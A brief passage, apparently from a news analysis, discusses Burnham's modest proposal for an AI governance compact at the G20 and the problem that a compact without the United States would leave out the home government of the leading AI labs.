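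Burnham's modest aims may suit that audience better than a treaty would, since a government can endorse openness and outside checks without giving an international body power over its companies. The G20 could go ahead without the United States, as it did in 2025, when the other leaders adopted a summit declaration despite an American boycott. But a compact without the United States would leave out the home government of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.
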